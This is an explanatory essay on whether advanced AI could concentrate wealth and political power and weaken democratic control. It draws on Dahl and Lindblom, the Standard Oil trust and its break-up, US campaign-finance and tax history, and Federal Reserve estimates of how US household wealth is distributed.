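# Concentrated wealth, corporate power and democratic control as AI advances

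## The argument and its terms

Democracies give each adult one vote, but some citizens have vastly more wealth than others. Political scientists have long asked whether such disparities undermine the equality of the vote. Robert Dahl opened *Who Governs?* (1961), a study of politics in New Haven, Connecticut, by asking who actually governs where nearly every adult may vote but some have far more money, knowledge and access to officials than the rest.

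Artificial intelligence (AI) has given the question a new form. Owners of companies and governments have long depended on large numbers of people to do their work, and economists and political scientists now ask what happens to ordinary citizens' influence if machines can do most of it. Some of them fear a slide into oligarchy, meaning rule, or decisive political influence, by a small wealthy group. The argument behind that fear has five steps:

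1. A small part of the population owns a large part of all wealth, including the shares of corporations.
2. Income is moving from workers to owners.
3. Economic power turns into political power.
4. Mass democracy has rested partly on the fact that owners and governments need people's work.
5. AI reduces that need.

If all five hold, advanced AI would give its owners more political power and everyone else less, and elections might not reverse the change.

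Steps 1 and 2 can be measured, though statisticians disagree about method and the results vary by country and period. Steps 3 and 4 are causal claims, which are harder to establish, and step 5 is a forecast. Showing that rich people often get the policies they want is not enough to establish step 3, since they may want what most other people want. Step 4 is harder still, because industrial work and mass voting spread in the same decades as schooling, trade unions and two world wars, and we cannot observe what would have happened without the factories.

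Readers can also accept some of the steps without accepting the others. A person can agree with the first three as a complaint about politics today without expecting AI to make any special difference. Someone who doubts that the rich run politics now can still worry about steps 4 and 5, because those concern the possible loss of a restraint on the powerful that most democracies have always had.

### Wealth, income and relative power

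Wealth, or net worth, is what a person or household owns minus what it owes at one moment. Income is what comes in over a period, such as a year. A young surgeon with student loans can have a high income and negative wealth, while a retired farmer can have a low income and high wealth. Step 1 is about wealth and step 2 is about income, so a figure for one cannot replace a figure for the other.

The labor share is the part of an economy's output or income that goes to workers as wages and benefits. The capital share is the part that goes to owners as profit, interest and rent. Capital here means everything productive other than human work, such as buildings, machines, software and patents. Suppose an economy's income grows from $100 to $200 while wages grow from $60 to $90. Workers earn 50 percent more, but the labor share falls from 60 percent to 45 percent.

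The elasticity of substitution measures how easily machines can replace workers. A growing stock of machines raises the capital share if this elasticity is above 1 and lowers it if the elasticity is below 1.

Capital's share of income can rise without ownership becoming more concentrated, since workers can own capital too, for instance through pension funds. The political scientist Carles Boix distinguishes the two in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy* (2021). Under full automation, where machines can do all work, owners of capital would receive all income. Boix thinks it is harder to predict how many owners there would be. High barriers to developing AI would leave ownership with a few very rich people, while lower costs of innovation could spread it.

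A family that doubles its income can live better whatever its neighbors earn, but its influence over a law depends on how hard other people push the other way. A hypothetical town has one factory owner and 100 other households, each of which spends 1 percent of its wealth on politics every year.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's wealth | $1,000,000 | $10,000,000 |
| Wealth of each other household | $20,000 | $40,000 |
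| Wealth of the 100 households together | $2,000,000 | $4,000,000 |
| Owner's share of all wealth | 33% | 71% |
| Owner's political spending | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Political spending of the 100 households | $20,000 | $40,000 |

Everybody in the town is richer. The 100 households can buy twice as much campaign advertising as before, so their absolute power, meaning what they can do with their own means, has grown. Their relative power, meaning their influence compared with the owner's, has shrunk. They used to outspend the owner two to one, and now the owner outspends them five to two. They still outvote the owner 100 to 1. The example relies on step 3, that money buys influence at a steady rate, which many political scientists dispute. If votes decide and campaign money changes little, the town is much more unequal but about as democratic as before.

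Democratic control, which is supposedly at risk, is the ability of citizens as equals to decide, through elections and law, what government does and what private power may do. This is a stricter test than whether a country holds elections. Jackson and Woolley (2025), in *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy*, warn that AI could speed up the concentration of wealth and power until only a façade of democracy remains, in which people still vote but their votes decide less.

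### Direct and structural power

Direct political power is influence that someone deliberately buys or exercises through campaign money, lobbying or media ownership. Structural power is the influence owners have because governments fear losing their investment, whether or not anyone lobbies.

Dahl's study of New Haven is the best-known case against the view that economic inequality produces rule by the rich. Property in the city was unequally held. In 1957 its fifty largest property owners, most of them corporations, made up less than a sixteenth of one percent of taxpayers and held nearly a third of the assessed value of all real property. But Dahl found that the same people no longer led in everything, as they once had. Before 1840 a tiny group of old families had the wealth, the education, the social standing and the public offices. Industrialists then took over the wealth and many of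 the offices, while the old families kept their standing. Later, politicians from immigrant, working-class families won office because they were popular with voters, though they had little money or status. Dahl called the result dispersed inequalities, meaning that there were several sets of leaders, each strong in a different resource. The general view that power in a democracy lies with many competing groups is called pluralism. Dahl did not consider this political equality, which New Haven was far from achieving.

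Charles Lindblom, who had earlier argued the pluralist case with Dahl, wrote the classic account of structural power in *Politics and Markets* (1977). A market economy leaves most of the large decisions about production to businesses, including where to build and what to invest in. Governments need those decisions to turn out well, but as Lindblom argued in *The Market as Prison*, a government can command only its own officials and must offer inducements to businesses. A July 1978 review of *Politics and Markets* in The New York Review of Books lists subsidies, tariffs, tax rebates and state-sponsored research among the usual inducements, and notes that businesses can threaten to perform poorly if they do not get what they want. Businesses do not always win, but a government that badly displeases them puts the whole economy at risk, and ministers know this without being bribed. Blokland,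 in *Politics is no Match for Business*, sees the same relationship between Elon Musk and the social democratic government of Brandenburg, the German state where Musk's car company, Tesla, opened a very large factory.

Lindblom also took direct power seriously. According to the account in The New York Review of Books, businesses put far more money into politics than unions or any other source, and they also spent heavily on advertising the virtues of free enterprise to the voters who were supposed to hold them in check. Still, Lindblom did not describe a dictatorship of business, since companies exercise their power piecemeal, each for its own ends, and elected governments can in principle restrain them, even if they rarely do so effectively.

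By then Dahl had changed his mind too. Pierson's *Goodbye to Pluralism?* (2015) recounts that in 1976 Dahl and Lindblom jointly conceded they had been wrong to treat business as one interest group among others. Most of their colleagues did not follow them. Researchers who looked for the political effects of unequal wealth mostly failed to find them. Pierson believes the effects are real and thinks these researchers looked in the wrong places. Structural power is especially easy to miss. If a legislature never debates a tax because its members expect employers to leave, there is no donation to trace and no vote to count. Claims about structural power are therefore hard to prove or refute, which is a fair reason for caution about them.

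Thomas Paster raises a more basic difficulty. If business has such power over governments, how did capitalist countries adopt social benefits and workers' rights, which raise employers' costs and limit their freedom? Part of the answer may be that workers had the same kind of power, because a factory stands idle without workers just as it does without investors.

### Why people's work might matter to democracy

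Boix's account of the history supports step 4. In the first industrial revolution, factories ran on unskilled labor, wages were low, and the vote extended at most to well-to-do men. The assembly line and the electric motor then shifted demand to semi-skilled and skilled workers, and their pay rose. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything), fell from about 0.5 in the late nineteenth century to about 0.3 in the rich North Atlantic economies by the middle decades of the twentieth. Social conflict eased, and by mid-century democracy was secure in all the advanced economies. In the postwar period, 75 percent of the most developed fifth of countries were democracies, compared with 9 percent of the least developed two-fifths.

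The timing is consistent with step 4 but does not prove it. Development brings many changes besides demand for skilled workers. Boix also describes influence running both ways, with democratic welfare states helping to produce the healthy, trained workforce that employers wanted.

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) argues that sufficiently capable AI and robots would end a mutual dependence between capital and labor that has lasted throughout history. Production, innovation and military strength would no longer depend on the size of a country's population. Elites would then have a motive to undo reforms such as public education, and no motive to pay for a basic income. Carvalho presents this as a tail risk, an outcome that is unlikely but very bad. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) summarizes a related idea, the "intelligence curse", which is based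 on a comparison with rentier states. These states live mainly on resource income rather than taxes on their people's work, so they have less reason to educate their people or leave them free.

*Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026) formally models a version of this worry. In the model, workers can revolt, and a revolt succeeds if enough of them join. Automation raises owners' income relative to wages, which makes revolt more tempting. A state that acts for the owners can slow automation, pay workers off through public spending, or repress them. The cost of paying them off grows as automation advances, while the cost of repression is a fixed proportion of output. Repression therefore becomes cheaper once the economy has accumulated enough capital, and in a society that starts out democratic, the owners come to favor a coup. The exceptions are economies where the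 threat of revolt is so weak that modest payments are enough, or where repression is very expensive.

That result depends heavily on the assumption about costs, and the history that Acemoglu and colleagues cite is mixed. The Mexican state repressed miners who feared displacement, whereas American authorities responded to the coal strikes of 1902 and 1943 with new ways of compensating miners. The economists themselves call for systematic evidence. Boix reasons that economic growth should make the wealthy more willing to accept taxes and democracy, because an extra dollar means less to people who already have many. In the model, however, growth makes them less willing, because the cost of keeping the peace rises with automation. Nobody has yet shown which effect would be larger in an economy transformed by AI.

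Critics of step 4 can also say that citizens have defenses besides their labor. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, gives the plainest version of this argument, which is that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Boix expects elections in rich democracies to push politicians to respond to new economic troubles, and is more worried about poorer countries with weak democratic institutions. Much of the disagreement is about whether voting can still protect citizens once they can no longer back it with the threat to stop work.

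Forecasts for step 5 vary widely. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* (2026) reports a survey of economists by the Forecasting Research Institute. Even assuming rapid AI progress, the economists expected US unemployment of only 6 percent in both 2030 and 2050. However, their forecasts for the share of adults in the labor force in 2050 ranged from roughly 45 to 65 percent. They disagreed more about the economic effects of capable AI than about how capable AI would become, so the arrival of more capable systems may not be enough to settle the disagreement.

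### Elite influence and discontent

Stephanie Bell, of the nonprofit Partnership on AI, and the economist Anton Korinek gave the argument its best-known modern form in *AI’s Economic Peril* (2023). They argue that AI may widen inequality by lowering the value of human labor while the gains go to a few. Their 2024 summary, *AI’s economic peril to democracy*, describes two ways this inequality damages democracy. The first is elite influence, as the winners have more means to bend policy and corruption grows. The second is discontent, as people who lose out turn against institutions and toward populists. A weakened democracy is less able to reduce inequality through taxes and regulation, so inequality rises again. Bell and Korinek think a sudden shock, such as mass displacement of workers, could greatly speed up this cycle.

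The routes need different conditions. Elite influence can grow while everyone still has a job, because it requires only that a few people become much richer and have a reason to spend their gains on politics. According to *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026), the huge investments that AI now requires provide such a reason, because they increase the technology industry's interest in regulatory capture, which means winning over the officials who are supposed to regulate it.

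Discontent depends on losses that people can see. A 2022 review of research on the US and Western Europe, which Acemoglu and colleagues cite, found that people who lose out to new technology tend to turn against the political status quo. In May 2026, though, *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* cited an open-ended poll in which at most 1 percent of Americans named AI as the country's most important issue. It offers an admittedly arbitrary guess that a real backlash would begin if unemployment rose by two percentage points and the public blamed AI. It also cites the New Deal, the American social reforms of the 1930s, which Franklin Roosevelt's advisers designed under pressure from sit-down strikes and populist movements. Angry citizens can wreck democratic institutions but have also forced them to serve citizens better, so the second route is less certain to end in harm than the first.

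### Two different shifts of power

Writing about AI often treats two shifts of power as one. The first is from many people to a few, such as the owners of AI companies or the heads of governments that use their systems. The second is from people to AI systems, as companies and states hand over more and more decisions until no person is really in charge. Researchers call the slow form of this second shift gradual disempowerment. Reducing one shift can leave the other unchanged or make it worse. Alignment, for example, is the work of making AI systems do what people intend, but the forum post *concentration risk is probably more important than alignment* argues that a perfectly obedient AI is a better tool for concentrating power than an unreliable one. Carvalho likewise asks who will control the people who control the AI. The five-step argument is about the shift from many people to few. Its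 last step, the falling need for human work, also opens the way to the shift from people to AI systems, in which today's billionaires could lose control along with everybody else.

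## The American trusts, 1870 to 1936

In the late nineteenth century a few very large companies took over much of American industry, including oil, sugar, whisky, lead and tobacco. Americans called them trusts, after a legal device developed by lawyers for Standard Oil, the best known of these companies. Over the next half century voters, legislators and judges partly curbed the trusts and their owners, so a democracy can limit the power of concentrated wealth. Whether a democracy could do so again depends on why those reforms worked. If they worked because owners and the state needed people as workers and soldiers, then that need was a protection citizens could lose, which would support step 4 of the argument.

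### How Standard Oil won the refining business

John D. Rockefeller and several partners founded the Standard Oil Company of Ohio in 1870 to refine crude oil, mainly into kerosene for lamps. During the 1870s, Standard's share of the American petroleum industry rose from about 4 percent to 90 percent, according to *The Problem of Bigness* (Lamoreaux 2019). Lower costs do not explain the rise well, because Standard's refineries were bigger than they needed to be to produce cheaply, and the company had neither special technology nor control of crude oil. New refiners kept entering the business, prices kept falling, and an agreement among refiners to limit competition collapsed in 1872.

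The railroads that carried the oil also wanted to stop undercutting each other. They planned an association of chosen refiners, the South Improvement Company, which would divide the oil traffic among the railroads in fixed shares. In return, its members would get a rebate on their own shipments and a "drawback", a payment on their competitors' shipments. Suppose the official rate was $1 a barrel and the rebate and drawback were 40 cents each. A member would pay 60 cents to ship a barrel, an outsider would pay $1, and 40 cents of the outsider's dollar would go to the member.

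Oil producers protested violently and the railroads dropped the plan, but for several months it looked as if refiners outside the association would be ruined. Rockefeller used those months to buy them out, and according to the Library of Congress (2020), he bought out, shut down or bankrupted 22 of his 26 Cleveland competitors in the first three months of 1872. Standard was then large enough to demand its own rebates, which helped it acquire most of the remaining independents.

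The Cato Institute's *Reappraising Standard Oil*, written from a libertarian viewpoint, disputes this account. Railroads have high fixed costs, so they commonly gave discounts to any large customer who could fill whole trains. Standard also built tank cars and leased them to the railroads, and Rockefeller was already a leading refiner before he accepted his first rebate. Lamoreaux agrees that Standard saved the railroads some money. But savings cannot explain the drawbacks, since a refiner saves a railroad nothing when a competitor ships oil. *The Breaking Up of the Trust*, a chapter from the journalist Ida Tarbell's 1904 history of the company republished by The Observatory, describes Rockefeller under questioning. He did not defend the discounts but denied that the trust paid lower rates than the public. Tarbell adds that three major railroads had granted rebates for much of the period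 from 1872 to 1888.

Kerosene buyers had less to complain about, because the price of refined oil fell from about 25 cents a gallon to under 10 cents during the 1870s, much faster than prices in general. Critics at the time worried more about how Standard Oil treated its competitors and what such a rich company could do in politics.

Ohio law did not let one corporation own stock in another, which made it hard to run the acquired refineries as a single business. Standard's lawyers got around this by creating a trust. In January 1882 the owners of some forty companies handed their shares to nine trustees and received certificates in exchange. The trustees voted all the shares, so they controlled every company even though no company owned another. Rockefeller held more than a third of the certificates.

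When Ohio's attorney general, David Watson, sued to dissolve Standard Oil, the Republican organizer Marcus Hanna wrote to warn him that the lawsuit was "a great mistake" for a man hoping for promotion in the party. Watson persisted and won in 1892, but the court only made the company leave the trust. Standard's owners eventually regrouped under a New Jersey corporation, because New Jersey now let companies own other companies. Hanna's letter is a case of direct political power, and it failed. The move to New Jersey worked much better. Other trusts followed, and state lawsuits against them dwindled. This is close to structural power, since a state that was strict with corporations could lose them to another.

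### Corporate money in elections

In the 1896 presidential election, the Republican William McKinley ran against the Democrat William Jennings Bryan, whom he accused of setting the poor against the rich. Hanna ran the Republican campaign, which raised $3.5 million, according to HarpWeek's *The Republican Campaign*. Standard Oil gave $250,000, about 7 percent of that sum. Corrado's *Money and Politics*, a history of campaign finance law, recounts that many other corporations reportedly gave $50,000 or more to national party committees in this period. McKinley won, though this does not prove that the money decided the election.

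State legislatures chose US senators until 1913, so a company that wanted a friendly senator had to win over only a majority of one legislature rather than a majority of the state's voters. Critics accused Standard Oil of bribing Ohio legislators to give a Senate seat to Henry B. Payne, whose son was the company's treasurer. The legislature investigated, with troubling but inconclusive results.

### What each reform changed

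More than a dozen states had antitrust laws before Congress passed the Sherman Act in 1890. The act made it a crime to combine "in restraint of trade" between states or to monopolize any part of that trade, with penalties of up to $5,000 and a year in prison. Justice John Marshall Harlan later recalled that Americans in 1890 feared "another kind of slavery", in which a few people and corporations would control the nation's business.

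At first the Sherman Act did little to prevent companies from combining. Between 1896 and 1904 about 1,800 firms disappeared into nearly 160 combinations, and Lamoreaux estimates that about a third of these began with more than 70 percent of their markets. Federal judges hesitated to act against state-chartered companies because they did not want to take away the states' authority over corporations. In *Loewe v. Lawlor* (1908) the Supreme Court also applied the act to a hatmakers' union that had organized a boycott.

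The Tillman Act of 1907 dealt with corporate campaign contributions. In 1904 the Democratic candidate for president, Alton Parker, accused corporations of buying influence with Theodore Roosevelt's administration through campaign gifts. Roosevelt denied it, but several large companies then admitted making large contributions. Life insurers caused particular anger because many of their policyholders were Democrats and the companies were spending these customers' money to elect Republicans, the legal scholar Adam Winkler explains in BackStory's *I Meant What I Said and I Said What I Meant*. The act's sponsor, Senator Benjamin Tillman of South Carolina, said that Americans saw their representatives as "instrumentalities and agents of corporations", according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia. Tillman had also led the effort to take the vote away from Black South Carolinians, so opposing corporate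 power did not always mean supporting democracy.

The act barred corporations and national banks from giving money to federal campaigns. That ban still stands, although corporations now have other legal ways to spend on elections. The act did not restrict gifts from corporations' owners, and the Center for Public Integrity points out that Roosevelt's own 1905 proposal had placed no limit on gifts from the people who owned and ran them. Some companies reportedly paid bonuses to employees who passed the money on to candidates. Congress added disclosure rules in 1910 and spending limits in 1911, but candidates mostly ignored them. A 1925 law replaced these rules and stood until the 1970s, but Corrado found that nobody was ever prosecuted under it.

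The U.S. Supreme Court broke up Standard Oil under the Sherman Act in 1911. The government had accused the company of taking rebates, cutting prices wherever a local rival appeared, spying on competitors and running sham independent firms. In *Standard Oil Company of New Jersey et al. v. The United States* (1911), Chief Justice Edward White wrote that the law forbade only unreasonable restraints of trade, a test known as the rule of reason. Size alone was not illegal, but Standard had plainly meant to drive others out. The court ordered the New Jersey company to hand the shares of its subsidiaries back to its stockholders, which split the business into 34 companies.

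This remedy divided the company but not its owners' fortunes. An owner of a tenth of the parent company's stock now had a tenth of its stake in each subsidiary. According to the Cato Institute, Rockefeller was worth about $300 million in May 1911 and more than $900 million at the end of 1913. Nobody is sure why. Michael Reksulak and colleagues tested the usual explanations in *Titan Agonistes* (2004) and found them all deficient, so the gain may owe little to the break-up. Even before the ruling, new oil fields and new competitors such as Texaco and Gulf had cut Standard's share of refining to less than 70 percent. The case shows that a government can reduce a company's market power without reducing the wealth of its owners, who can still spend it on politics.

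Two constitutional amendments followed in 1913. The Sixteenth allowed a federal income tax, which the Supreme Court had blocked in 1895. The top rate was only 7 percent at first, but Congress could now raise it without another amendment. The Seventeenth let voters elect senators directly. Bribing a legislature could no longer win a seat, but candidates now had to pay for statewide campaigns, so wealth could still influence who won. In 1918 Truman Newberry beat the car manufacturer Henry Ford in a Republican Senate primary in Michigan after Newberry's committee spent close to $180,000, almost 100 times the state's legal limit. The Supreme Court threw out Newberry's conviction in 1921, ruling that Congress had no power to regulate primaries.

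The New Deal went further than earlier reforms because it strengthened workers as well as restraining owners. In 1935, the National Labor Relations Act protected the right to form unions, bargain collectively and strike, and the Social Security Act set up old-age pensions and unemployment insurance. A tax law that year raised the top income tax rate to 79 percent, but only on incomes above $5 million, which almost nobody had. As unions grew, they became a major source of money for the Democratic Party, and business faced an organized opponent with its own funds. Opponents of the unions in Congress responded in 1943 by banning gifts from union treasuries to federal candidates, and they made the ban permanent in 1947.

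### Votes and organized labor

The simplest explanation for these reforms is that most voters wanted them. Elections did matter. The Democrats took the House of Representatives in 1910 and reopened the disclosure law the next year, and Franklin Roosevelt had very large majorities in Congress in 1935. If votes alone were enough to win such reforms, citizens would keep this protection even in an economy that no longer needed their work.

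However, the history of taxation suggests that votes alone do not lead to heavy taxes on the rich. In *Why Might Governments Tax the Rich?*, the political scientists Scheve and Stasavage collected the top rates of income and inheritance tax in twenty countries over two centuries. Countries that gave all men the vote early did not also tax the rich early. Weak bureaucracies cannot explain this, because even a fairly weak state can tax inheritances. Secret ballots and direct elections also made surprisingly little difference. High inequality did not reliably lead to higher taxes, although high taxes were followed by lower inequality. One possible reason voting did not lead to heavy taxes on the rich is that many voters thought it fair for everyone to pay the same rate. The finding concerns only taxes, so voters could still have been behind the antitrust and campaign finance laws.

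Organized labor depended on employers needing workers. On December 30, 1936, workers occupied General Motors plants in Flint, Michigan. The right to bargain had been law for almost eighteen months, but the company recognized the union only in February 1937, after the strike had crippled its production. In this case the law had little effect until workers stopped the factories. Elsewhere the effects of the law and of workers' power to stop production are hard to separate, since the politicians who passed the law needed workers' votes as well as industrial peace.

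### Mass war

Scheve and Stasavage think that war was the main cause of high taxes on the rich. They distinguish three ideas of fairness in tax debates:

- Equal treatment means that everyone pays the same rate.
- Ability to pay means that the rich pay a higher rate because they miss each dollar less.
- Compensation means that the rich pay more because the state has favored them in some other way.

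*Taxing the Rich* (Scheve and Stasavage, 2015) finds that the most persuasive argument for taxing the rich at higher rates is that it compensates for other ways the state favors them. This persuades many people who would otherwise prefer a single rate. In the nineteenth century, reformers argued that an income tax would make up for taxes on everyday goods, which fell mostly on the poor. The argument gained much more force during the world wars, when governments conscripted men but not capital and owners profited from wartime demand. Britain's Labour Party called for a "conscription of wealth". In 1914 David Lloyd George, then Britain's finance minister, said that while millions volunteered to risk their lives, men who could not volunteer would not "grudge a fair share of their possessions" (quoted in the same book).

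American tax rates fit this theory only in part.

| Year | Top federal income tax rate | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 1913 | 7% | Peace, first year of the tax |
| 1918 | 77% | First World War |
| 1925 | 25% | Peace and prosperity |
| 1932 | 63% | Depression |
| 1936 | 79% | Depression and New Deal |
| 1944 | 94% | Second World War |

The theory predicts the rise in the top rate during the First World War and the fall after it. But by 1936, after eighteen years of peace, the rate was higher than in 1918. War also cannot explain the Sherman Act, the Tillman Act or the amendments of 1913, which all came before the United States had fought a mass war overseas.

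Dorr and Shin (2020) add another limit in *War, inequality, and taxation*. Using data from up to 18 countries, they find that mass war raises taxes on the rich only where elites lack the economic resources to prevent it. The poor want the rich to pay more in exchange for conscription, but the rich expect the war to reduce their wealth and so want lower taxes. If they are right, even a state that badly needs soldiers may fail to tax a sufficiently powerful elite.

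Scheve and Stasavage doubt that the rich simply bought the lower taxes of recent decades. Canada abolished its inheritance tax in 1971 and Sweden in 2004, although private money plays a much smaller part in politics in both countries than in the United States. They think high taxes became hard to defend once the memory of wartime sacrifice faded. They do not expect that sacrifice to return, because railroads made mass armies possible and precision weapons and drones have made them unnecessary. Their explanation depends more directly than the others on the state needing ordinary people, and it implies that much of that need disappeared before advanced AI arrived.

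### Economic crisis and divided elites

The Great Depression probably helps explain the tax increases of the 1930s and much of the New Deal, but hard times do not always lead to reform. About a quarter of the American labor force was out of work in 1933, and business leaders had lost much of their authority. The depression that began in 1893 was also severe, yet it was followed by Bryan's defeat and the great wave of mergers.

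The 1930s also fit step 4 poorly. Employers needed fewer workers than they had in decades, yet workers won more from Congress than ever before. A crisis can evidently bring reform through votes and fear of unrest, even when labor is plentiful. But most people still had jobs, and industry could not run without them, as the Flint strike showed. The Depression is therefore evidence of what happens when labor is cheap, which is different from what would happen if nobody needed it.

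Splits among elites did not depend on ordinary people's work. Many of Standard Oil's most effective opponents were other business owners. Oil producers defeated the South Improvement Company. Tarbell's brother was the treasurer of Pure Oil, a competitor, and supplied inside information for her articles. His boss there was a leading witness before the federal commission that investigated Standard. The Cato Institute takes this as evidence that the case served competitors and not the public. It also means that the public had allies with enough money and expert knowledge to keep fighting a company as rich as Standard. Politicians were also divided, even within the party that Watson and Theodore Roosevelt shared with Hanna.

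Such allies have their own interests, though. Pure Oil wanted a fair chance to sell oil but had no reason to want higher taxes on oil fortunes. This may be part of why the reforms before 1914 restricted what companies could do but took little from their owners. Heavy taxes on the largest incomes came later, when the government was drafting millions of men or facing mass unemployment.

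## Who owns American wealth and American corporations

The break-up of Standard Oil weakened the company but made its owners richer. Step 1 of the argument is about owners, and the usual evidence for the United States comes from the Federal Reserve, the central bank. Beren's *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (2026) reports that the richest 1 percent of households held 32.5 percent of household wealth in the second quarter of 2026, the highest share since the series began in 1989, while the bottom half held 2.3 percent.

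| Group | Share of wealth | Total | Average per household |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.1% | 15% | $28 trillion | $204 million |
| Rest of the top 1% | 17.5% | $32.5 trillion | $26 million |
| Next 9% | 36.4% | $68 trillion | $5.5 million |
| Next 40% | 28.8% | $54 trillion | $1 million |
| Bottom 50% | 2.3% | $4.3 trillion | $63,000 |

The dollar totals for the two richest groups come from *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich* (Osmonbekov, 2026). The total for the bottom half comes from *Net Worth Held by the Bottom 50%* (2026), a series in the St. Louis Fed's FRED database. The other totals, and all the averages except the first, follow from the shares.

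The top 1 percent, about 1.4 million households, now own roughly $60 trillion, slightly more than the $58 trillion owned by the bottom 90 percent. In the third quarter of 2025, each group held about $55 trillion, according to CBS News' *Wealth inequality in America just hit its widest gap*. But the next 9 percent, successful professionals and business owners, hold the largest share, so much of the concentration has little to do with billionaires.

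The wealth of the richest Americans follows the stock market, because more than half of the top 0.1 percent's assets are stocks and mutual funds. This group's net worth was $25.1 trillion in the first quarter of 2026, according to FRED's *Net Worth Held by the Top 0.1%* (2026), and nearly $28 trillion three months later. A $2.9 trillion rise in its stocks and funds accounted for the whole gain. The bottom half, with 500 times as many households, gained about $125 billion in the same three months. Eric Zwick, an economist at the University of Chicago whom Osmonbekov interviewed, suspects that the split between the very rich and the merely rich reflects recent economic shocks more than a deep change in the economy. If he is right, a fall in technology shares would partly reverse that split.

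The bottom half's wealth depends more on house prices because most of it is in mortgaged homes. If a family has a $200,000 house and a $180,000 mortgage, a 10 percent fall in house prices wipes out its $20,000 of equity. The bottom half's share of wealth was 3.5 percent in 1989 and peaked at 4.1 percent in 1992, then fell below 1 percent after the housing crash of the late 2000s.

### How the Federal Reserve makes the estimates

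The United States has no register of what each household owns, so the Fed combines two sources. Its national balance sheets give the total value of each kind of asset and debt but not who holds it. Its Survey of Consumer Finances shows who holds what, but it covers only a few thousand families (4,367 in 2025) and comes out every three years. The Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview* describes three steps for joining them:

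1. Statisticians adjust the definitions so that the survey's categories match those of the national balance sheets.
2. They estimate each group's holdings for the quarters between surveys, and forecast them for the quarters since the last one.
3. They work out each group's share of every asset and debt, and apply those shares to the national totals.

For example, if a group holds 25 percent of all stocks in the adjusted survey and the national total is $64 trillion, the Fed credits the group with $16 trillion. The survey leaves out the people on *Forbes* magazine's list of the 400 richest Americans, so the Fed adds their wealth separately.

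The second step is less reliable because every quarter after the third of 2022 is extrapolated from the 2022 survey, as the Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts* notes explain. The record 32.5 percent therefore combines a well-measured total with a projection of who holds it. The Fed published that figure in September 2026 and the results of its 2025 survey in October. In its summary of the new survey, the Fed calls wealth inequality "little changed" since 2022, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The Fed Calls Wealth Inequality "Little Changed." Its Own Tables Disagree* (2026), a blog post critical of that wording. The 32.5 percent figure may be revised down when the Fed adds the new survey to the series.

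Zwick points out that the Fed assumes every group holds the same mix of stocks. If the very rich have a larger fraction of their stocks in the companies that have gained most from AI, the Fed's series understates their wealth.

In the survey alone, however, the top 1 percent's share of wealth fell from a peak of 39 percent in 2016 to 35 percent in 2022, according to Kuhn and Ríos-Rull's *Income and Wealth Inequality in the United States* (2025). The quarterly series is lower partly because it counts traditional pensions, which pay a set amount for life. The survey's measure of net worth leaves them out. Those pensions were worth $16.7 trillion in mid-2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Recent Developments* (2026), and many belong to middle-class families.

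The top share of wealth can be "little changed" even when the poorest families face real hardship. The survey found that median net worth in the poorest quarter of families fell from $3,800 to $1,700 after inflation, but this quarter owns so little that losing half of it barely moves any national share. *Americans 75 and older are wealthiest age group, Fed survey finds* (Rugaber, 2026) reports that the median for the richest tenth rose 31 percent to $3.6 million. Bureaucracy Times specifies that this tenth is the families with the highest usual incomes, who are not exactly the wealthiest. The proportion of families who had fallen behind on a loan payment in the past year rose from 12.2 to 19.6 percent.

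Age explains part of the inequality. Families headed by someone 75 or older are now the wealthiest age group, while median wealth for families headed by someone under 35 is $33,000. Many of those young families will be much richer at 60, but very few will ever have $204 million.

### Estimates from tax returns

Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman (2016), in *Wealth Inequality in the United States since 1913*, estimated wealth from the income it produces, as reported to the tax authorities, rather than from the survey. Suppose Americans report $100 billion of interest in a year and national accounts show $5 trillion of interest-bearing assets. The average return is 2 percent, or $1 of interest for every $50 of assets, so a person who reports $1 million of interest is estimated to own about $50 million of these assets. By this method, the top 0.1 percent's share of wealth rose from 7 percent in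 1978 to 22 percent in 2012.

Matthew Smith, Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick (2023), in *Top Wealth in America*, objected that rich people earn higher returns than others on the same kind of asset. A rich investor may own corporate bonds that pay 4 percent, while an ordinary saver has a bank account that pays almost nothing. If the investor receives $1 million of interest, the bonds are worth $25 million, but the original method would value them at $50 million. The error is worst when interest rates are low, as they were after 2008, because the method then converts each dollar of interest into a very large sum. Using returns that vary by group, Smith, Zidar and Zwick estimated that the top 0.1 percent held 15.7 percent of wealth in 2016.

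Saez and Zucman later changed how they treated interest, which lowered their estimate, though it stayed above their critics'. They could also point to the *Forbes* list, which does not rely on tax returns and shows that the 400 richest Americans' share of national wealth has roughly tripled since the early 1980s.

| Estimate | Evidence | Year | Top 1% | Top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saez and Zucman | Tax returns, one return per type of asset | 2012 | 42% | 22% |
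| Smith, Zidar and Zwick | Tax returns, varying returns | 2016 | 34% | 16% |
| Kuhn and Ríos-Rull | Household survey | 2022 | 35% | not given |
| Federal Reserve | Survey and national totals | 2026 | 32.5% | 15% |

The estimates cover different years, so the gaps between them are not all due to method. Still, nobody in this dispute puts the top 1 percent's share of all wealth much below a third in recent years. Smith, Zidar and Zwick also find that this share rose, by 6.6 percentage points between 1989 and 2016. They disagree with Saez and Zucman about how fast it rose and how much the very richest own. This disagreement matters for arguments that an oligarchy has suddenly emerged, but much less for step 1, which requires only that wealth be highly concentrated.

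### Counting Social Security as wealth

Sylvain Catherine, Max Miller and Natasha Sarin raise a more radical objection in *Social Security and Trends in Wealth Inequality* (2020). Ordinary Americans have less reason to save because the government has promised them a pension. The researchers argue that if a private pension counts as wealth, the promise of Social Security should too. They estimated the present value of everyone's future benefits, minus the payroll taxes people still have to pay, and added it to household wealth. By this measure, Social Security made up nearly half the wealth of the bottom 90 percent, and top wealth shares had changed little in three decades.

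The result is sensitive to interest rates. If a couple expect $30,000 a year for 20 years, those payments are worth about $490,000 today at an interest rate of 2 percent, but only $374,000 at 5 percent. Rates fell for most of the period that Catherine, Miller and Sarin studied, which raised the estimated value of the same monthly check, but they have risen since.

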